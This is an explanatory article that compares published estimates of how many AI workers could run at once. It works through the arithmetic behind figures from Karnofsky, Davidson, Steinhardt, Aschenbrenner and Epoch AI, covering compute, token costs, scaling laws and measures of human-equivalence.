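# How many AI workers could run at once? Published estimates compared

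## What do these estimates count?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and whoever holds the file can run as many copies at once as the available chips allow. Since 2022, several researchers and company heads have estimated how many copies of a system able to do human work could run at once. The number matters because labour limits economic growth and research. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can double.

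Published estimates vary widely. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each writing ten words a second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that one company will run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed, and later repeated the phrase in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Epoch AI's 2025 figure for OpenAI is 7 million "digital workers". Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) gives a figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each. Epoch AI's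 *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye 2026) estimates tens to hundreds of millions of agents running at once, or 1.9 billion if they use a cheaper model.

### The division they share

Copies, fast copies, workers and copies-for-a-year are different units, so these numbers do not yet sit on one scale. Underneath them, though, is roughly the same arithmetic:

copies = (compute pool × share used for running AIs × utilisation) ÷ running cost per copy

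human-equivalents = copies × speed multiplier × adjustment for working hours

The compute pool is the hardware that an author assumes is available: the cluster that trained one model, everything one company has, or all the AI chips in the world. Authors usually measure it in FLOP/s, the number of floating point operations (FLOP) it performs each second. A floating point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Because chips differ, many authors convert them to H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of 2024, is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion). In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million, based on the electric power capacity the company disclosed. Counting the whole world's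 chips instead of one leading company's therefore raises an estimate about ninefold, even if the assumptions about AI stay the same.

No company uses all its chips to run finished models, because some go to training, experiments and producing training data. Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's hardware went to running models in 2025. Dean allocates only 6% of the leading company's hardware to its AI researchers at the end of 2027, but counts service to outside customers separately.

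Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it delivers in practice. Language models generate text one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators recover some of the lost speed by running many copies together, so that one fetch produces a token for each copy. Even so, Epoch AI assumes that chips running models reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed.

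The remaining quantity is the compute needed to run a copy, in FLOP/s, which is the FLOP per token multiplied by the number of tokens the copy writes per second. To produce a token, the chip multiplies each parameter (a number in the model's file) by an input and adds the product to a running total. These two operations make 2 FLOP per parameter. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so only these active parameters count. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which gives 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. This leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

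A hypothetical company illustrates the calculation. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents, uses half of them to run its model, and gets 20% of their rated speed, which leaves 5 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. The model has 250 billion active parameters, so each token takes 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If each copy generates 100 tokens a second, it needs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the company can run 1 million copies at once.

The weak point in this calculation is the H100-equivalent, which compares chips only by how fast they do arithmetic. An agent, meaning a model that works through a long task with software tools, also has to keep a long record of its work in the chip's memory, and newer chips have improved much more in memory than in arithmetic. Epoch AI's index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew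 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s by this index. The H200 is the improved version of the H100. The index can also be inaccurate, since the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput in a test with the model Kimi K3. Still, tracking the number of agents by FLOP/s alone would have missed a good part of that year's growth.

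### Four quantities under one name

Concurrent copies are the simplest thing to count. Li and Bye count agents, defining each as one continuously running session of a model. But the number of sessions depends on how fast each one has to be, so a count of copies is incomplete without a speed. The invented company could slow its copies from 100 tokens a second to 10 and, in theory, run 10 million of them on the same chips. For this reason, AA-AgentPerf, a hardware benchmark that NVIDIA describes on its developer blog, counts concurrent agents only while the system meets set targets for writing speed and for the wait before the first token.

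Human-equivalents are the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to a person. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, a copy that writes 100 counts as ten people, and the company's 1 million copies become 10 million human-equivalents. The slower arrangement with 10 million copies also comes to 10 million, so this unit is steadier than a count of copies. However, it doesn't show how quickly a task can be finished. Ten copies at human speed write as many words in a day as one copy at ten times human speed, but only the fast copy can finish a long chain of dependent steps in a tenth of the time.

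The multiplier also varies with the type of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, equates the output of 6.8 million digital employees with that of 68 million to 680 million humans for code and documents. It assumes no such gain for clicking through desktop programs, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person for the same task. Amodei similarly warns that the physical world, or the software a copy is using, may respond too slowly for his estimated 10- to 100-fold speed advantage to matter.

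AI-years measure an amount of work, as worker-years do. One AI-year is one copy running for one year at human speed, so 12 million AI-years could be 12 million copies running for a year or 144 million running for a month. Karnofsky's "several hundred million" is a figure of this kind. He calculates about 300 million years of running time in a footnote, and the number of copies running on any given day depends on how quickly the hardware completes those years.

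Some estimates count workers on an eight-hour day. Chips run for 24 hours, so each human-equivalent does the daily hours of three employees, and the company's 10 million human-equivalents become 30 million workers. Some also allow for weekends. Li and Bye equate 1.9 billion nonstop agents with 8 billion full-time workers, a ratio of 4.2, which is the 168 hours in a week divided by a 40-hour working week. At the same ratio, their range for the most capable models, 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. They adjust for hours but not for speed. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers of 2025 also work eight-hour days, so they correspond to about 2.3 million human-equivalents running around the clock.

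For the invented company, then, with the same chips and the same model throughout:

| Unit | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent copies at 100 tokens per second | 5 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 5 × 10¹³ | 1 million |
| Human-equivalents, running nonstop | × 10 for speed | 10 million |
| Work done in one year | 10 million × 1 year | 10 million AI-years |
| Workers on an eight-hour day | × 3 for hours | 30 million |
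| Workers on a 40-hour week | × 4.2 instead of × 3 | 42 million |

A newspaper could print any of the five as the number of "AI workers" and be right about the arithmetic.

### What one human is worth

The table is based on the assumption that a person thinks at 10 tokens a second. That figure is a choice, and authors have used three yardsticks to compare models with people: the computation a brain performs, the rate at which a person produces words, and the number of tokens a model spends on a task of known length. Each yardstick sets how much output counts as one person's on work the model can do, but doesn't show that the model can do a given job.

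The oldest measure is the computing power of the human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. He gives most weight to counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in sufficient detail, which gives a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He puts less trust in scaling up from parts that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina. He uses the brain's energy budget to set a rough upper limit, and only briefly discusses estimates based on communication within the brain. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

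An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so by this estimate one fully used chip is equivalent to one person. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the same chip could be equivalent to anything from a hundred people to a hundredth of one. He describes his figure as the amount of arithmetic that would suffice given the right software, which might be very hard to write, and enough memory and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data out of its memory). It does not measure the compute an AI system actually uses. In 2020 there was no human-level system to examine, so there were few better ways to estimate how much compute one would need. The compute used by today's language models can be estimated directly, and it can be far lower. A copy in the invented company uses a twentieth of Carlsmith's figure while writing at ten times the assumed human rate.

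Measuring human work in tokens avoids the need for neuroscience. Epoch AI starts from a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, or a little over 8 a second. Aschenbrenner took 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue, about a fifth of Epoch AI's rate, which makes any estimated population about five times larger. There is no obvious way to choose between the two rates, because much of what people do at work does not pass through their heads as words. The result also depends on whether the tokens a model reads count along with those it writes. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from text they have already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Counting all of those tokens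 as work would inflate the estimated workforce several times over.

A token rate also assumes that a model's token is worth one of a person's. Counting tokens per task avoids that assumption. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has timed people on software tasks and run models on the same ones. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. By Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed, a person would get through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so the model uses between 3 and 33 times as many. Where measurements exist, this seems the best of the three yardsticks because it compares finished work with finished work, but the result holds for only one model on one family of tasks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest.

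The choice of yardstick changes the count more than the choice of unit did. Using Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the invented company's 30 million eight-hour workers become 150,000. If its model used as many tokens per task as GPT-5, there would be between 1.1 million and 11 million. Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's real hardware also varied widely, with about 100,000 workers by the brain estimate and 80 million by thinking speed.

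## How do Karnofsky and Davidson turn a training run into a population?

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so the earliest estimates, by Karnofsky and Davidson, inferred the compute pool from the training run, the months of computation that produce a model's parameters. Training a large model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, and the chips are still there when training ends. Training-run reuse is the assumption that the company then switches all of them to running the finished model. Under this assumption, a population estimate needs only the FLOP that training took and the FLOP/s that one copy requires.

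### Karnofsky's 300 million AI-years

In a footnote to his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of an H100's rated speed. The rest is one division:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

He rounds this to 300 million. Both inputs come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train and run a "transformative" AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computing power of the brain, which she called biological anchors. Karnofsky describes her report as a bounding exercise. To keep the example concrete, he reads it as predicting that such an AI will arrive as a single system from a single training run, although the report does not predict this.

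He also moved away from Cotra's central figures, because he wanted to picture a world where human-level AI comes fairly soon, around 2036. He assumes that running the model takes a tenth of the compute in her central estimate. His training run is about ten times what she expected to be available by 2036, but near the low end of what she thought might be necessary. It falls at roughly the 30th percentile on her "short horizon" assumption, under which a model can learn from tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes. Together these choices make his answer much smaller than the one her central figures give. Dividing her median training requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP by her central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run the model gives about 3 trillion AI-years.

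The number of concurrent copies depends on the length of the training run, which the footnote doesn't give. If training lasted a year, the hardware delivers 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. It can run 317 million copies at once, and they would take another year to use as much compute as the training run did. If training lasted 100 days, the company must have over three times as much hardware, which can run 1.16 billion copies at once for 100 days. Karnofsky's phrase "for about a year each" fits the one-year case. Even that case needs the equivalent of 32 million H100s at full rated speed, about twice the world total in January 2026.

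From there Karnofsky goes to a population of "billions or more" without further arithmetic. He expects copies that do human-level work to earn money, which the company can use to buy or rent more hardware, and copies that do research to find ways of running more copies on the same hardware. If the company only bought hardware, and doubled its stock every year as companies can now, 317 million copies would become 1 billion in about 20 months. Yearly doubling is a generous assumption for a stock already larger than today's world supply. After a 100-day training run, however, the company would already have enough hardware to run the first billion copies.

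### What 10³⁰ FLOP would cost

In 2021 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Karnofsky's training run would have cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Cotra had assumed that maximum spending on a single run would rise from about $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040. At 2021 prices, nobody could have afforded the training hardware that is later supposed to run the copies.

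Computation has become cheaper since. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* of 2023 gives a rental price of $1 an hour for an Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100, which delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that price a dollar buys 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2021 bill of $10 trillion drops to $2.8 trillion. Fortune (2024) cites Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, as saying that the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year while efficiency improves 1.3-fold, so the cost roughly triples. If a dollar keeps buying 1.3 times as much computation each year, the $10 trillion falls to about $200 billion by 2036. Starting from the 2023 rental price, the bill falls to about $90 billion by the same year.

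Both figures are close to the ceiling Cotra expected for 2040. The objection is therefore strong against predictions of a 10³⁰ FLOP run in the 2020s, and fairly weak against predictions of one in 2036. A developer that followed Sevilla's trend of fourfold growth a year would reach 10³⁰ FLOP seven or eight years after GPT-4, but would have to spend several thousand times what GPT-4 cost.

But even at 2021 prices, $10 trillion spread over 317 million AI-years is only about $32,000 to run one copy continuously for a year, or $3.60 an hour. At Davidson's rental price, the same copy costs $1 an hour because it needs exactly one A100. The objection therefore limits how large the first population could be, but it doesn't undermine the claim that companies would find human-level copies worth running.

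A company that rented its training chips would also have none left when the lease ended, and would have to pay the same amount again to run its copies for the full total of AI-years. When readers raised this, Karnofsky answered that a developer able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. That seems plausible, but the population then depends on a second round of funding, which his division leaves out.

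### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Davidson applied the method to a model that already existed. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post, he takes an outside estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training and assumes that it lasted four months. The chips must then have delivered about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He puts the cost of one token at 10¹² FLOP:

3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹² FLOP per token = 3 million tokens per second

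3 million tokens per second ÷ 10 tokens per second per copy = 300,000 copies

In an interview Davidson spoke of ten words a second, but the written calculation uses ten tokens a second. Ten words is about 13 tokens, which would lower the count to 225,000 copies. Over the four months, the 300,000 copies would complete about 95,000 AI-years of work.

The figure of ten tokens per second is more a definition than a measurement. Davidson counts an AI as expert-level when each token it produces is as useful as 0.1 seconds of an expert's thought, so ten tokens a second equal one expert. GPT-4 did not meet this standard, and he didn't claim that it did. His figure of 300,000 counts copies of GPT-4, and they would be human-equivalents only if they were copies of a later model that met the standard. He also excludes systems that get expert results by thinking for much longer than an expert would, or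 by combining many weaker AIs. This exclusion now matters because today's leading models often use many more tokens on a task than a person would.

Davidson notes that the chips could not have stored 300,000 separate copies of GPT-4's parameters, but didn't need to, since many tasks can share one stored set. He doesn't account for the memory that each task's own record takes up. This memory doesn't matter much for short answers, but it could lower the count considerably for agents that work for hours.

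The calculation also overstates the total by assuming that the reused chips reach the same useful speed when running the model as when training it. Chips tend to reach less of their rated speed when generating text token by token than when training a model on known text. On the other hand, a company usually has more hardware than the cluster that trained its latest model, so more chips could be available to run it.

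For the next two generations, Davidson makes what he calls a simple assumption, that each model has ten times the parameters of the one before and trains on ten times the data. Training compute then rises a hundredfold per generation while the compute needed to generate each token rises only tenfold, so the population grows tenfold. That gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. Davidson adds that if GPT-6 were as good at AI research as OpenAI's average researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions. His GPT-5 and GPT-6 are hypothetical models defined by their size, and they share only their names with OpenAI's later products.

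### Why the count grows with the square root

Davidson's tenfold steps are based on a result that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla. They studied how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more training text. They got the best results by increasing both in equal proportion as compute grew, with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter.

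Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that a running model also performs, and the other four go to working out how to adjust the parameter. So:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 20 tokens per parameter this becomes:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters = 120 × parameters²

parameters = √(training FLOP ÷ 120)

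The formula gives 500 billion parameters for GPT-4's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 10¹² FLOP in total, which is the figure Davidson uses.

Now the developer spends the same amount of computation again, this time on running the model:

tokens produced = training FLOP ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens

The compute used for a training run can generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size, because training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running the model takes 2. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and both grow with the square root of training compute. Total AI-years therefore grow with the square root too. If training runs don't get longer and the human token rate stays fixed, so does the number of concurrent copies,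 which means that 100 times the compute gives 10 times the copies.

The formula also implies that Davidson's GPT-6 would need a hundred times as many training tokens as GPT-4, which, on these assumptions, was trained on 10 trillion.

The same formula gives a much lower result than Karnofsky's for his training run. A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP has 91 trillion parameters and needs 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each token. At ten tokens a second, one copy uses 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 18 times Karnofsky's figure, so the 317 million AI-years fall to about 17 million. Karnofsky based the compute needed to run a copy on estimates of the brain, which don't depend on the training run, while Davidson's figure rises with the size of the run. For any run of this size, that difference accounts for the whole gap between their results.

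### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, forecast the properties of a large language model in 2030, including how much work the hardware that trained it could do. He took seriously the possibility that running out of text could be a limit.

He starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training it took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and generating each token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the same computation would produce about 900 billion tokens. He assumes people think at 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute, a little slower than Davidson's rate. At that pace, the tokens represent 3,400 years of work.

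He combines two forecasts to estimate a 2030 training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 33,000 times GPT-3's. Multiplying the 3,400 years by the square root of 33,000, about 180, gives 620,000. The Chinchilla result implies that GPT-3 was also four times larger than it should have been for its training compute. Correcting for that cuts the compute needed to run a copy by a factor of four and brings the total to 2.5 million.

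Steinhardt then adjusts for data. If developers could use only high-quality text, which they might exhaust by 2026, the total would grow just 8-fold from GPT-3's level instead of 180-fold. He estimates that training models on text they write themselves could raise the growth to 300-fold, because producing and filtering that text adds to the computation behind each training token. His central guess is about 100-fold, and his final figure is 1.8 million AI-years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. His stated factors multiply to about 1.4 million, but the discrepancy is small compared with the range, which he says is probably too narrow.

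To convert AI-years into copies, Steinhardt assumes the training run lasted at most 1.2 years, which leaves enough hardware for 1.5 million copies at human speed. A 100-day run would imply 6.6 million. He gets a similar number by estimating demand. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he estimates they received about 50,000 person-days of text a day. With 20 times as many users, OpenAI would need hardware for about 1 million copies just to answer them. The agreement is mildly reassuring because this calculation doesn't use the training run, although the twentyfold growth is a guess.

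Steinhardt is also more careful than Davidson about speed. Davidson suggests that 10 million copies at human speed could instead be 1 million at 10 times human speed or 100,000 at 100 times, with the same total output. According to Steinhardt, once the chips are producing as many tokens as they can, making each copy *k*² times faster divides total output by *k*. His model runs at 5 times human speed by default, and speeding it up 25-fold, to 125 times human speed, would cut its output by four fifths. By Steinhardt's rule, Davidson's 10 million copies would become 10,000 at 100 times human speed, with the combined output of 1 million people.

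Steinhardt counts work at human speed but doesn't assume human skill at every task. He expected the model to beat people at some tasks, fail at others that people find easy, and need resetting or outside feedback after several human-days of work. His 1.8 million is therefore a weaker claim than Karnofsky's 300 million, which describes AIs able to do more or less everything a person can do from a computer. He cites Karnofsky's estimate as 100 million copies for a year each, a third of the footnote's figure, and thought even that "a bit high" for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP. He would have expected about 18 million from his own square-root scaling, and the Chinchilla formula gave 17 million.

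### Davidson's conditional 3 trillion

A much larger number, 3 trillion AIs, appears in the report that Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wrote for Open Philanthropy. The report models how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Davidson calls an AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks AGI, for artificial general intelligence. In one passage he supposes that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, that this is a tenth of all the computation available in the year, and that another tenth goes to running AGIs that do software research. He sets the running cost at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s:

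10³⁶ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s = 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 3 trillion years

All of this happens within one year, so 3 trillion AI-years means 3 trillion copies running at once. The ratio of training compute to running compute is the same as in Cotra's central figures, and the available compute is a million times what Karnofsky's training run uses.

Davidson used this calculation to argue that developers with so much computing power to spare would not have waited for a 10³⁶ training run, not to forecast how many AIs there will be. They could have trained a smaller model earlier and made up for its weakness by running it longer or running more copies. On that reasoning, AGI would come sooner, while the hardware and the AI population were still much smaller.

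*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's summary of the report, gives his median training requirement as 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and also includes a case with about 10³¹. If each worker takes the same amount of computation to run, the lower requirement reduces the population from 3 trillion to 32 million. Meeting the higher requirement through hardware alone would take about 20 million times the AI hardware the world had in January 2026, though better algorithms would supply part of the difference. A figure that changes by a factor of 100,000 with one uncertain input is of little use as a population estimate.

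Set out with their units, the estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Training run (FLOP) | Running cost at human speed (FLOP/s) | Total work (AI-years) | Concurrent copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10¹³ | 95,000 | 300,000 for 4 months |
| Davidson, hypothetical GPT-5 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 950,000 | 3 million for 4 months |
| Steinhardt, GPT-2030 | 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ (implied) | 1.8 million | 1.5 million for 1.2 years |
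| Davidson, hypothetical GPT-6 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 9.5 million | 30 million for 4 months |
| Karnofsky, arrival around 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 317 million for 1 year |
| Davidson, conditional case | 10³⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 3 trillion | 3 trillion for 1 year |

### GPT-5 did not grow tenfold

Davidson's hypothetical GPT-5 has 5 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of the real GPT-5, but Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which would make it 17 to 100 times smaller. Even the top of that range is below the 500 billion parameters that Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

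One reason is that the Chinchilla result minimises only the cost of training. A company that serves a model to millions of people also pays for every token the model produces, so it can save money overall by training a smaller model on more text. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token lower the cost further. As far as outsiders can tell, developers of later models have also gained less from adding parameters than from training models to reason at length before they answer.

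More copies can run if each token takes less compute. If active parameters stay constant, the number of copies grows in proportion to training compute, so a hundredfold larger run supports a hundred times as many copies rather than ten times as many. The hardware Davidson imagined for GPT-5 could run 50 million to 300 million copies of a model of the size Epoch AI guesses, at ten tokens a second, whereas he expected 3 million.

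Long reasoning lowers the number of human workers those copies equal. At Davidson's rate, a person gets through 36,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million on a task that takes a person an hour. After this correction, the 50 million to 300 million copies equal between 2 million and 100 million people on software tasks, the only ones where this has been measured. The low end is close to Davidson's original 3 million only because two large errors in his assumptions offset each other.

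The same figures can be used to estimate the compute needed for an hour of human work without relying on the brain or Chinchilla. The estimate ranges from 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range.

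## What lies behind Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers and Amodei's "country of geniuses"?

Karnofsky and Davidson had to estimate how much computation one AI worker needs, but Aschenbrenner used market prices instead. If a chip rents for $1 an hour, and $1 buys 33,000 tokens from a leading model, then one chip presumably produces about 33,000 tokens an hour. He set out the calculation in June 2024, in a footnote to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei published his figure four months later without a calculation, so readers can only examine it by working out what would be consistent with his wording.

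### From chip rent to researchers

Aschenbrenner estimated how many AI researchers a leading laboratory could run once a model can do their job, which he thought could happen by the end of 2027. He expected chip fleets equivalent to "10s of millions" of A100s by then. He gave no exact number, but his total of a trillion tokens an hour implies 30 million. He priced tokens at $0.03 per thousand, the rate OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4.

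30 million chips × $1 per chip-hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour

100 tokens per minute × 60 minutes = 6,000 tokens per human-hour

1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 167 million human-equivalents

Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million, then sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers. Without the rounding, the result would be 83 million. His researchers work day and night, so 100 million of them would work as many hours as 300 million people on eight-hour days. The phrase "hundreds of millions" of AIs in the chapter's summary fits his total before the deduction better than the final 100 million.

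He compares the fleet's daily output of 24 trillion tokens with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that holds about 30 trillion tokens once duplicates are removed.

Prices are useful here because OpenAI has never published GPT-4 Turbo's size or how efficiently its chips run, and the price reflects both. But the price also has to cover staff, profit and idle chips, so an estimate based on it probably understates what the hardware can do. If OpenAI sold tokens at a loss, the estimate would err in the other direction. Davidson's figure for GPT-4 is 10¹² FLOP per token. If GPT-4 Turbo needs the same, an A100 running at 5% to 30% of its rated speed, Epoch AI's range for chips that run models, would produce between 56,000 and 340,000 tokens an hour. That is 2 to 10 times what Aschenbrenner's price implies.

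The size of the fleet is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner starts from training clusters, which he expected to be nearly a thousand times larger by 2027, presumably compared with GPT-4's. He puts such a cluster at more than 10 million A100-equivalents and adds that the fleets that run models should be much larger. By Davidson's figures, GPT-4 trained on about 30,000 A100s, so a thousandfold increase would give the full 30 million for training alone.

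An A100 has about a third of the rated speed of an H100, so 30 million A100s equal roughly 9.5 million H100s. That is nearly two thirds of the world total in January 2026, and between five and six times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025. If OpenAI doubled its stock every year, it would reach that size in 2028. Aschenbrenner's date therefore looks about a year too early for a single company, though not for the industry. He doesn't say clearly which he means, but he compares his 100 million researchers with the few hundred at one laboratory, which suggests one company. The phrase "10s of millions" also leaves a wide range, since the same calculation gives 28 million researchers with 10 million chips and 250 million with 90 million.

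Aschenbrenner's decision to hold back half of the chips is also a guess. He considers the shortage of computation for experiments the most important limit on what automated researchers could achieve, which is a reason to reserve more. If a company used only 6% of the same fleet to run AI researchers, which is the share Dean allocates, it could run 10 million researchers.

### Does the price of a token stay flat?

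GPT-4 Turbo could not do an AI researcher's job. The calculation therefore works only if a far more capable model costs about as much per token in 2027 as GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024.

Aschenbrenner supports this partly with past prices. By mid-2024 developers paid less to use GPT-4 than they had paid for GPT-3 when OpenAI released it, even though GPT-4 was much more capable. He also notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4 is the relevant one because it tracks the price of the best model available. Gemini's price shows that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, but an AI company can spend that saving on running a bigger model, which would keep the price of the best model the same.

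His other argument uses Chinchilla scaling, under which the cost of each token grows with the square root of training compute. Aschenbrenner applies the rule to "effective compute", meaning the computation spent on training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In the full series, Aschenbrenner (2024) puts growth in each of the two at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a hundredfold in four years. Over those four years:

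100 × 100 = 10,000 times the effective compute

√10,000 = 100 times the cost per token

100 ÷ 100 = no change, if better algorithms cut the cost of running the model as much as they cut the cost of training it

He concedes that improvements in training don't always carry over to running a model, but notes that developers also find savings that apply only to running one. He claims only that a roughly constant price "doesn't seem crazy".

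The argument needs smaller savings than he assumes. Training a Chinchilla-style model with 100 times the computation gives it only 10 times the parameters, because better algorithms don't add parameters. Savings of a factor of 10 would therefore keep the cost per token flat, and he assumes a factor of 100. Developers needed even less if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 has fewer active parameters than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

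Aschenbrenner holds both the token price and the $1 hourly rent of an A100-equivalent constant, but computation gets cheaper. If its cost falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, the rate Sevilla gives for efficiency, an A100's worth of computation rents for about 46 cents an hour by 2027. At an unchanged token price, 46 cents buys about 15,000 tokens, so the 100 million researchers become 46 million. The calculation needs constant computation per token, which means that token prices have to fall as fast as chip rents.

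List prices since 2024 fit his assumption fairly well, which is a good result for a forecast about models that didn't exist yet. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million output tokens, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $10. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in April it charged $125 for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model offered only to selected organisations. After the deduction for experiments, his assumed fleet provides $15 million of chip time an hour. If only the token price changes, that would pay for 250 million researchers with GPT-5, 100 million with Opus 4.6 and 20 million with Mythos Preview.

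Aschenbrenner's estimate fails because it assumes too few tokens per task. He expected models to use more tokens as they reasoned for longer, and argued that he had already allowed for this by counting 100 tokens a minute for each human-equivalent, the rate of a person's internal monologue. That is 6,000 tokens an hour, but GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour-long software task, which is 17 to 167 times as many.

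At Aschenbrenner's prices, an hour of human-level work costs 18 cents. With GPT-5 it costs between $1 and $10, even though each token costs a third as much. At that rate, the same $15 million an hour pays for 1.5 million to 15 million researchers.

This correction treats every token as output, but most of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter are reread text, for which companies usually charge much less. If the same is true of GPT-5's hour-long tasks, the corrected population could be several times larger, though getting back to 100 million would still require a large discount. The lack of measurements outside software matters less here than it would for an estimate of all office jobs, because Aschenbrenner is writing about AI research, which is mostly software work.

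### Trading copies for speed

Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers are human-equivalents. He assumes that each copy runs at about 5 times human speed, roughly as fast as GPT-4 on its release, so there should be 20 million copies. He says a company could instead run fewer, faster copies, with about 1 million at 100 times human speed.

He uses Steinhardt's rule, by which one copy running *k*² times faster replaces *k*³ parallel copies. Raising the speed from 5 to 100 times human speed is a factor of 20, so *k* is about 4.5 and *k*³ is about 89:

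20 million copies ÷ 89 ≈ 220,000 copies at 100 times human speed

220,000 × 100 = 22 million human-equivalents

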